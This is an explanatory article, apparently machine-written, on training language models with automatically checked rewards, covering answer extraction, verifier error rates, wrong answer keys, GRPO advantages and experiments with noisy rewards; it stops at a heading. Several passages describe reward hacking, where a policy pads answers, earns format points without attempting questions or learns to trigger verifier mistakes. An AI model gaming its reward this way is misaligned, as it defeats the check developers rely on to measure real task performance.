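# Automatically checked rewards on closed-form questions, and their limits for open-ended answers

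## Reinforcement learning and the two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by scoring each response with an automatic check. In the simplest case, a developer collects questions with known answers, and a short program gives the model 1 when its final answer matches the known one and 0 when it does not. The method works best for multiple-choice and yes/no questions, because the program has only a single symbol to compare. It works badly for essays, advice and most other long answers, which developers have mostly scored with an older method that uses a second neural network to predict how good people would find a response.

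A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It produces a response by drawing tokens one after another according to these probabilities. Since each draw involves chance, the same prompt can lead to many different responses, some more likely than others, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers in reinforcement learning call both this distribution and the model they are training the *policy*.

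Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then makes them useful for particular tasks. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference fine-tuning, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains it towards responses that people judge to be better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it towards responses that pass a check. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste and RLVR as teaching judgment.

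### The training loop

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own responses, whereas imitation requires someone to write a good response first. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe a loop with three steps: sample responses to a prompt from the model, give each one a number, and adjust the model's parameters so that responses with higher numbers become more likely. The loop then repeats with the slightly changed model.

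Each adjustment is small, so a training run needs many responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, skipping supervised fine-tuning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each response against the others sampled for the same question.

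The reward is a single score for the whole response. Even when a response is 5,000 tokens long, the score does not indicate which tokens earned it. The training algorithm also does not need a formula for how the score depends on the text. The score can come from a person, a neural network or a ten-line script, so developers can change the source of the reward without changing the rest of the training loop.

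Most versions of the loop include a brake. Written out, the policy π is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy and r is the score. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving. Clay and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's language fluent, and it makes it harder for the policy to drift towards strange responses that happen to score well. The strength of the brake varies a good deal in practice. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which left the policy free to travel a long way.

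### A learned score and a checked score

In RLHF, r is the output of a *reward model*. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a neural network on many such choices to score the preferred response above the rejected one. The trained network can score responses that nobody has judged. A language model can also make the comparisons instead of people. For the reward model that scored helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the developers had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair of responses four times, with the order assigned at random. They averaged the four judgments and discarded pairs without a clear preference, leaving 66,000 pairs.

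In RLVR, r comes from a *verifier*, which automatically checks whether a response is correct. A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program, for instance one that checks whether the chosen letter is C. A model-based verifier is a language model that checks, for instance, whether "the Sun's gravity" means the same as "gravitational pull of the Sun". In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) write each output as a pair (z, y), where z is the reasoning and y is the final answer. The verifier takes only y and the stored answer y*, not z, and returns 1 or 0.

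A question from Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which add up to 77. Suppose the policy produces two responses. One is a bare line of addition that ends in 77. The other defines prime numbers, lists them neatly but wrongly includes 1, and ends in 78.

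A reward model scores each response on its whole text. It might give 0.4 to the bare line with the correct sum and 0.9 to the neat list that counts 1 as a prime, or the other way round, depending on whether the people who supplied its training preferences tended to catch such slips or to reward clear layout. If the neat list scores higher, the next update makes the policy more likely to explain itself well and to count 1 as a prime. A rule-based verifier extracts the final number from each response and compares it with 77, so it always gives 1 to the bare line and 0 to the neat list. The next update makes the correct sum more likely, but the neat list gets no credit for its good explanation.

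Lambert contrasts this with a different kind of prompt, "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics." The reward model can still score the response, since it can score any text, but the verifier has no number to extract and no answer key to compare it with. A good explanation has to be clear, accurate and complete, and thousands of different texts would qualify.

### Closed-form questions and open-ended tasks

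A *closed-form question* has one fixed short answer, such as an option letter, yes or no, or a number. Asking for the sum of the primes is one example, and "Is 91 a prime number?" is another (it is not, because 91 is 7 times 13). An *open-ended task*, such as explaining opportunity cost, has many acceptable responses. A *reference answer* is a stored answer to compare responses with. For closed-form questions it is the answer key, which is 77 for the primes question. An open-ended task can also have a reference answer, such as an explanation written by an economist, but a good response can differ from it in nearly every word.

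"Closed-form" describes only the answer, and the reasoning before it can be very long. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry, biology and related subjects, each with four to eight options. The checked answer was a single option, yet the developers let R1-Zero generate up to 32,768 tokens per response, and later 65,536, the length of a short book. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. The developers prompted the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers, so the program could find the answer however much text came before it. Because the program checked only the answer and not the reasoning, a lucky guess received the same reward as a careful derivation.

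A task can be verifiable without being closed-form. A programming exercise has many correct solutions, but a verifier can still check one by running it on test inputs and checking the outputs. Lambert recounts that the team that named RLVR originally planned to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards", and that the final name fits better because some tasks have a reliable check but no single true answer. Code is the main example. Another is an instruction such as "answer in fewer than 100 words". A program can count the words in any response, but the count doesn't show whether the response is good.

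A verifier can reject a correct response (a *false negative*) or reward a wrong one (a *false positive*). Suppose the correct answer is 77. A program that takes the last number in the text as the answer will score "the sum is 77, from 8 primes" as 0, because the last number is 8. A program that only searches the text for 77 will reward a response that mentions 77 but gives 78 as its final answer.

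*Reward hacking* is raising the reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure. For example, a policy might pad its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher. Rule-based rewards can be hacked too. In one experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its output contained a particular film quotation. They also penalized length, because the model might otherwise have rambled until the quotation turned up.

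### How the method spread

Training a model on whether its answers are right is an old idea, and Lambert calls it almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. He traces its use in language models to methods such as STaR and TRICE, which in 2022 and 2023 used known answers to encourage step-by-step reasoning. The difficulty was getting the gains without damaging the model's other abilities.

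The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 for any other. The training set had 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems with a known answer (7,473 at grade-school level and 7,500 harder ones), and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could test. Scores rose on the test sets that matched the training tasks, but the average across all evaluations did not always rise.

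The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, describes three ways of assessing responses, with the strictness of the check depending on the kind of answer a question called for. DeepSeek used rules wherever they could validate the answer, because it considered them resistant to manipulation. When a question had a correct answer that could be worded in different ways, a model judged whether the response matched it. When there was no correct answer, as in creative writing, a model scored the response without a reference answer.

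RLVR became widely known through reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Lambert counts OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, as the first to deploy this kind of training successfully. DeepSeek published its method. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its rewards depended only on the final result and the format of the response.

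DeepSeek still used learned rewards to train R1, because the finished model needed to write and converse as well as calculate. The developers kept these rewards away from reasoning tasks, mainly for fear of reward hacking. The training data combined mathematics, code, science and logic problems, which rules or tests could check, with 66,000 general prompts, which reward models scored. This division depended on how easily answers could be checked as well as on subject matter. The mathematics set left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine, and many of the logic puzzles were multiple-choice so that a program could mark them.

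By late 2026, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer could call reinforcement learning "a standard stage of language model post-training" in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), and they noted that the computing power devoted to it was growing rapidly. The range of checkable tasks has also widened. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a 2026 reference book, Kyars includes formal proofs, tool use and the environments in which AI agents act.

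Writing remains hard to check automatically. Kyars holds that the more verifiable a task is, the more developers can improve models at it, and describes writing as "extremely unverifiable". Yet writing is a large part of what people want from these systems. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI usage data in which it makes up roughly a quarter of ChatGPT use and about 40% of work-related messages. Developers would like a reward for essays that is as dependable as the one for the primes question. Whether they can have one depends on how much of that dependability comes from the question having one short answer and an answer key, and on what they lose when they give up that form.

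## How an automatic check turns an answer into a score

A rule-based verifier has to find an answer before it can score it, so the prompt tells the model how to mark its answer. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained openly released models in the same way as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, starting straight after pretraining. Like R1-Zero's prompt, theirs asked for separate markers around the reasoning and the answer. It also asked for the final result in a "box", a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula. A typical verifier then extracts the answer from the completed response, normalizes it (removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces), compares it with the key and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

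For example, the question "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:10. How many minutes does the journey take?" has 90 as its key. If the policy works through the times and then writes "90 minutes." between the answer markers, extraction returns "90 minutes." and normalization strips the full stop, the unit and the space. This leaves "90", which is the same text as the key, so the reward is 1.

If the policy had written "90.0", the two texts would differ, and the program would need another test that compares them as numbers. Many verifiers run several tests in sequence. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four verifiers, one of which tries an exact text match, then a numerical match within a small tolerance, then symbolic algebra, which can recognize that two formulas are equal.

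Every normalization rule is a guess about which differences between answers matter. If the reference answer is 90 minutes, stored as 90, stripping units lets "90 minutes" match, but it also lets "90 hours" match. The correct answer "1.5 hours" becomes 1.5 and scores 0. A developer can add a rule that converts hours to minutes, but that rule may still miss "an hour and a half".

The prompt usually fixes the format of only the last line, because models answer better when they can reason first. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models with and without this reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the models averaged 43.1% when they had to reply with only "Final answer: X" and 73.6% when they could reason before writing that line. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the averages were much closer, at 59.4%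 and 62.0%.

### Rewarding the format

When the markers are missing, a strict program has nothing to compare and returns 0, even if the right answer appears elsewhere in the text. Some developers therefore add a *format reward*, which gives points when the markers are present and in the right order, whether or not the answer is correct. DeepSeek used such a reward for R1-Zero.

Suppose the format is worth 0.1 and a correct answer is worth 1. A correct answer in the right markers earns 1.1, a wrong one in the right markers earns 0.1, and a response without markers earns nothing. The 0.1 rewards even a model that rarely solves the problems for writing answers that the program can find. But the model can also earn 0.1 without attempting the question.

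Hu and colleagues left out the format reward. A correct answer outside the markers earned nothing, so the reward for correctness already favored using them. With their prompt, the untrained models often produced the format, and they soon learned to do so reliably. In early experiments, Hu and colleagues also found that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking. But all their models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and a model that almost never produced the markers by chance would have little to learn from without a format reward.

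### One question in four forms

A developer can ask about the train journey in several ways, and the choice decides which steps of the check can go wrong.

| Form | Question | Key | Correct responses that a simple program may reject | Steps that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does the journey take 90 minutes? | yes | "It does" | Extraction, key |
| Four options | How long is the journey? A) 70 minutes B) 80 minutes C) 90 minutes D) 130 minutes | C | "90 minutes", without the letter | Extraction, key |
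| Number | How many minutes does the journey take? | 90 | "ninety", "1.5 hours" | Extraction, normalization, comparison, key |
| Sentence | Describe how long the journey takes. | The journey takes an hour and a half. | "You will be on the train for ninety minutes." | All of them, comparison above all |

No other option letter means the same as C, so normalization only has to remove brackets and ignore capitals. A number can be written in many forms, which the developer has to foresee. Exact comparison is close to useless for a sentence, so developers usually use a model-based verifier instead.

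### Finding the option letter

Extraction programs usually try a strict pattern first and looser ones if it fails. The official program for MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it can fall back on any such letter that stands alone. *ABCD* (2026) used a similar first pattern, which matched more than 95% of outputs from most models but only about 70–80% from two DeepSeek models. The fallback is risky because "A" and "I" are also English words, so a response that ends with "I am not sure" could be read as choosing option I.

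Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often extraction fails outright. On ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions, the failure rate was below 1% for 29 of their 36 models. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it reached 51.1% for OLMo-3 32B. They cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, so many of the longer ones probably ended before the final line.

A program can also extract the correct answer and still mark it wrong. Across the multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B's rule-based score was 23.8 percentage points below its accuracy as scored by a model judge, and failed extraction accounted for only 0.5 of those points. The rest arose when the program compared the extracted text with the key, probably because the extraction pattern kept everything after "Final answer:", so that "C) 90 minutes" failed an exact match with "C". Gemma-3 27B lost no points this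 way, presumably because it wrote only the letter. These figures come from testing finished models. During training, a score of 0 for unreadable answers gives the policy an incentive to change how it writes.

An option letter is easy to check only with a program written for letters. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify, a widely used library for comparing mathematical answers, on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. The library judged 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of algebraic expressions correctly, but only 19.4% of multiple-choice answers. A program that rejected everything would have scored 50%, so either the library accepted many wrong options or the test counted a missing verdict as an error. Hu and colleagues, who used the same library, left multiple-choice questions out of their training data because their reward function could not check them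 reliably, while DeepSeek kept such questions in.

### Measured errors on freer short answers

Programs can usually find the numerical answer in a response, but comparing it with the answer key causes more trouble. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a program that tries four patterns in order: a number after a row of hash signs, a boxed number, a number after "the answer is", then the last number in the text. The program failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of responses. In a hand check of 500 responses reported in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a similar program had a success rate of 98.7%, with 0.9% false positives.

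Xin's audit tests this step on its own. Xin took 4,990 stored answers, 2,000 of them constructed to cover rare forms, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Every rewrite is therefore correct and every rejection is a false negative, so nobody has to judge the cases individually. The four verifiers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

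Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of answer it is said to handle, so the number of rewrites ranged from 22,953 to 31,266, even though Xin calls the inputs identical. A comparison between two configurations of Math-Verify is more reliable, because both judged the same 31,266 pairs. Their verdicts differed on 49.9% of those pairs.

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. In Math-Verify's default configuration, 93.0% came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The verifier that chains three tests returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, but it rejected none of the others. Xin did not train any models, and real responses don't contain these variations in equal proportions, so the percentages don't estimate how often training goes wrong.

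*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a common rule-based program, Prime Verifier, on real responses. The researchers had a model with 7 billion parameters answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but were marked wrong by the program. Two language models then marked these again, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

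The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the program wrongly rejected fewer than one in ten of them.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, such as "odd" in one and "any odd number of participants" in the other. Formatting came next, and then notation, for example when the key gives a range as an interval and the response gives it as an inequality. Some of the paper's examples are debatable. It lists 85.71 as a correct answer where the key is 600/7, and 1.3% where the key is 1.27%. Many examiners would reject both, so the 38.5% figure depends partly on how much rounding the two models allowed.

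*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a third measurement. According to the survey, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key is 1/3.

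TinyV, from Xu and colleagues' paper of the same name, is a small language model that rechecks a response only when the rules have rejected it. It added about 6% overhead to training. With TinyV in the training loop, one 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5% on four mathematics tests, against 51.8% with rules alone. Nearly all of the gain came from a test that Xu and colleagues had built from hard-to-verify answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on the other three tests differed by about a point in either direction. Because TinyV can only turn a 0 into a 1, it removes false negatives at the risk of adding false positives, and Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

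### Why rules reject more than they wrongly accept

A rule-based verifier accepts an answer only when one of its rules converts that answer into the key. Correct answers can be written in many ways, and the verifier produces a false negative when it rejects one whose form the developer did not foresee. It accepts a wrong answer only if a rule makes that answer identical to the key, and a rule that strips spaces cannot change 80 into 90.

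Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept on average only 35% to 58% of correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* also found that rule-based checkers often fail to recognize equivalent answers written in other formats.

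A numerical tolerance that is too wide breaks the pattern. The three-test verifier in Xin's audit accepts an answer *a* for a key *k* when

$$|a-k| \le 10^{-4}\,|k|$$

For the train journey, the margin is 0.009 of a minute, so the verifier rejects any wrong whole number. When the key is 10,000, the margin is 1, so 10,001 passes. Xin tested answers that were wrong by exactly one, and the verifier accepted none of them when the key was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers rejected all the wrong answers. A relative tolerance suits measured quantities such as a distance, but a question that asks for a count needs an exact match.

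### Wrong answer keys

Better extraction and comparison cannot fix a wrong answer key. If the key to the four-option train question wrongly lists B, the program gives 0 to every response that correctly answers 90 minutes and 1 to every response that answers 80. This one error produces both false negatives and false positives each time the question comes up in training, and on a yes/no question, a wrong key reverses every reward.

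Gupta and Joshi collect several estimates of how common such mistakes are. Errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps in mathematical solutions. Annotation errors affected 62% of a sample of questions that ask for a database query. In another experiment, 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were actually correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Xu and colleagues also found three questions with wrong keys by using two marking models.

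These figures come from code, database queries and mathematics, so they are weak evidence of the error rate for option letters. A one-letter answer key is less likely to be incomplete, but the person or model that chose the letter can still be wrong. The only remedy reported in the survey for wrong reference answers is to recheck the labels.

### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can look for faults in the program before training a policy on it. One established method of testing software is *fuzzing*, which involves running a program on large numbers of odd inputs and watching for failures. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls (the structured commands with which a model operates other software). Ray generated responses whose correctness was known in advance, including some with contradictory answers, missing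 markers or slightly wrong numbers. Ray then ran each response through a faulty verifier and a stricter one. The responses that only the faulty verifier accepted showed what needed fixing.

The faulty mathematics verifier accepted any response whose first number matched the key, and it let through 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28. Ray added the faults on purpose, so the initial figure doesn't indicate how often verifiers in real use fail, but the sequence shows which repairs were worth making for these inputs.

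Ray also ran the test on existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 wrong responses. In all 10, the right value appeared somewhere in the prose but was not marked as the final answer. Whether these count as errors depends on how strictly the task defines an answer. A stricter program built on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, while Math-Verify could read 90.

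A low false-positive rate can therefore be misleading on its own. A third program, which validates tool calls, accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but it had failed to read any of them. Ray recommends reporting a verifier's error rates together with how many responses it can read and how many it accepts. The test set also needs correct responses in several formats, because a program that rejects everything will pass a test made only of wrong responses.

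## How a right-or-wrong reward changes the model

A reward of 1 or 0 is of little use until the training algorithm compares it with something. If the policy always answers a question correctly, another correct answer calls for no change, but a correct answer to a question that it usually gets wrong is worth reinforcing. GRPO makes this comparison within a group of responses to the same question. It gives each response an *advantage*,

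$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

where r is the reward of that response. A positive advantage makes the response more likely at the next update and a negative one makes it less likely. The larger the number, the stronger the push.

Suppose the policy answers the question about the train journey eight times and gets it right twice. The group's mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the wrong responses to the correct ones. Eight blind guesses at a four-option question would also include two correct answers on average, and with two correct, each would receive the same +1.73.

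Every token in a response gets the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct response therefore becomes more likely, and the sound steps in a response that goes wrong only at the end become less likely. Training favors useful steps only over many responses, because they appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) writes GRPO's advantage in terms of the success rate s (the share of correct responses). The advantage is √((1−s)/s) for a correct response and −√(s/(1−s)) for a wrong one, so the rarer result gets the advantage of larger magnitude. If one response in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If seven are correct, the wrong one gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

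### Why medium difficulty teaches most

When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group takes as much computation as any other, but its rewards do not change the model. Gupta and Joshi note that these groups are common even with a correct verifier, and that a variant of GRPO called DAPO filters them out.

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability s, the chance that a group of eight answers is all right or all wrong is s⁸ + (1−s)⁸. This chance is below 1% when s is 50%, 43% when s is 10%, and 92% when s is 1%.

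Even when a group does contain both kinds of response, very easy and very hard questions move the policy less. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled the average effect of GRPO on a single question. With a perfect verifier, the success rate changes at a speed proportional to

$$[\,s(1-s)\,]^{3/2}$$

which is greatest at s = 0.5. At a success rate of 10% the speed is about a fifth of that maximum, and at 1% it is less than a hundredth. Rad and colleagues point to experiments by Bae and colleagues (2025), who also found that models learned most from questions they answered correctly about half the time.

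### A verifier that makes random mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that every reward is right. To include errors, let the false-positive rate (FPR) be the share of wrong responses that the verifier rewards, and the false-negative rate (FNR) the share of correct responses that it rejects. *Youden's index* combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, the verifier rewards correct and wrong responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. At J = −1, it reverses every verdict, as a wrong answer key does on a yes/no question. The rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 has a J of about 0.90. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study measured 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a language-model verifier, which gives a J of about 0.50.

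Rad and colleagues show how J enters the advantage. A correct response earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference between them is J. Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \text{FPR} + Js$$

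where q is the average reward on that question. Take the question with a 25% success rate again, and suppose that FPR is 10% and FNR is 20%. Then J is 0.7, q is 0.275 and σ is about 0.447, so the gap is 1.57. With a perfect verifier it was 1.73 + 0.58 = 2.31. These errors have removed about a third of the push towards correct answers.

In the same model, the success rate changes at a rate proportional to (J/σ)[s(1−s)]². Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, the success rate climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, the policy drifts without systematic improvement. If J is negative, the success rate falls towards zero. As long as J is positive, noise affects only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training without reward errors.

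That result assumes that the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the response is correct. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. The result also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty, and a smaller J weakens the pull of the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that under a fixed penalty, noisy training still ends above the starting model but strictly below the level that clean training reaches, however long it runs.

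### Experiments with deliberate errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python programming problems. They used unit tests to check whether each answer was correct, then flipped the verdicts at random at chosen rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 problems with eight responses per problem and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

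| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved on the first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The experiment clearly shows the change of direction at J = 0, and a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. It is weaker evidence for "rate, not fate", because the noisy runs ended below the clean one and Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data, so nobody knows whether they would have caught up.

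The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. When most responses are wrong, a few false rewards among them can easily outnumber the rewards for correct responses. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress when there are no false negatives, and the opposite happened. The gap J/σ fits the results better. At a success rate of 13%, σ is about 0.19 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 when they are all false positives, so the push towards correct answers is more than twice as strong with false negatives.

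Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance of wrong rewards on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a second network's prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of the group. They flipped the rewards of all responses to randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions flipped, the model rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a best score of 72.02%, against 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where J averages zero, training failed.

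Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fared much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J averages 0.4 at that noise level and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning ability before training, since it also did poorly with clean rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared patterns of error in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded the share of tests each program passed. When they flipped whole groups of responses at random, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the clean result of 89.0% at every rate they tried up to 20%. It was two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, so one point is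 less than one problem. The uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping responses individually lowered the score more than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4% with individual flips, 89.1% with whole-group flips and 90.0% without noise. The individual flips had only two runs, but the ordering was the same for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer.

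Plesner and colleagues also ran a small test on multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0% before training and 60.0% after training with clean rewards. It scored 60.4% with whole-group flips at 5% and 60.3% at 30%. They ran each setting once, and the trained models' scores differ by less than one question out of 198. The test gives no sign that noise helps, but it suggests that training with a reward for the correct option letter can still work when the reward contains a good deal of random error.

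El Mansouri and colleagues reported the largest losses, after flipping individual rewards while training five small models on mathematics. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B fell 30.7 points on GSM8K, from 65.7% to 35.0%. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points on the harder MATH test, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2. J was 0.3 for both models, so J alone cannot predict the size of a loss.

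### Why the losses differ

Part of the explanation is how the errors are distributed within a group. Flipping all eight rewards in the earlier example turns +1.73 into −1.73 and −0.58 into +0.58. If this happens to one group in ten, the nine correct updates outweigh the reversed one, and the average update is 80% of what it would be without errors. Groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong still have no effect.

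Individual flips also disturb those uniform groups. At a 10% flip rate, a group of eight wrong responses has a 57% chance of containing at least one false reward. If there is exactly one, the response that receives it gets an advantage of +2.65. These false advantages favor no particular response, so they cancel out over many groups, but they make every update noisier. Lv and colleagues chose whole-question flips because they expected individual flips to have little effect on the final result. Experiments by Plesner and colleagues and by El Mansouri and colleagues suggest otherwise.

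The training setup also matters. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a weaker reward signal could not change the model enough to match the result with clean rewards. They also left out clipping, a common limit on how far one round of updates can change a probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

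A correction tested by El Mansouri and colleagues suggests how much the strength of the reward matters. A developer who knows the error rates can make the average reward correct again by subtracting FPR from each reward and dividing by J. In the version of GRPO that the researchers mainly used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, this amounts to dividing every advantage by J. The correction only strengthens the reward relative to the penalty, without identifying which verdicts were wrong. Yet with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, it raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% from clean training. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction helps the model generalize. A simpler reading is that the reward was too weak relative to the penalty even in the clean run.

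Wrong answer keys cause another kind of error, because they reward the same wrong answer every time the question returns. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, so that it would often produce the rewarded answers. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss across five mathematics tests of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Training entirely on wrong keys did no better than rewarding the format alone. The correction for random noise also failed here, even with the true error rates.

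*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested a similar kind of error on more than one model family. It took 96 responses to each chosen question and made the most frequent wrong answer the new key. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions, which suggests that they had memorized the wrong answers. J is negative on keys like these, so the Qwen result contradicts the simple theory, and something other than the information in the reward must have improved those models.

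### Gains from random rewards

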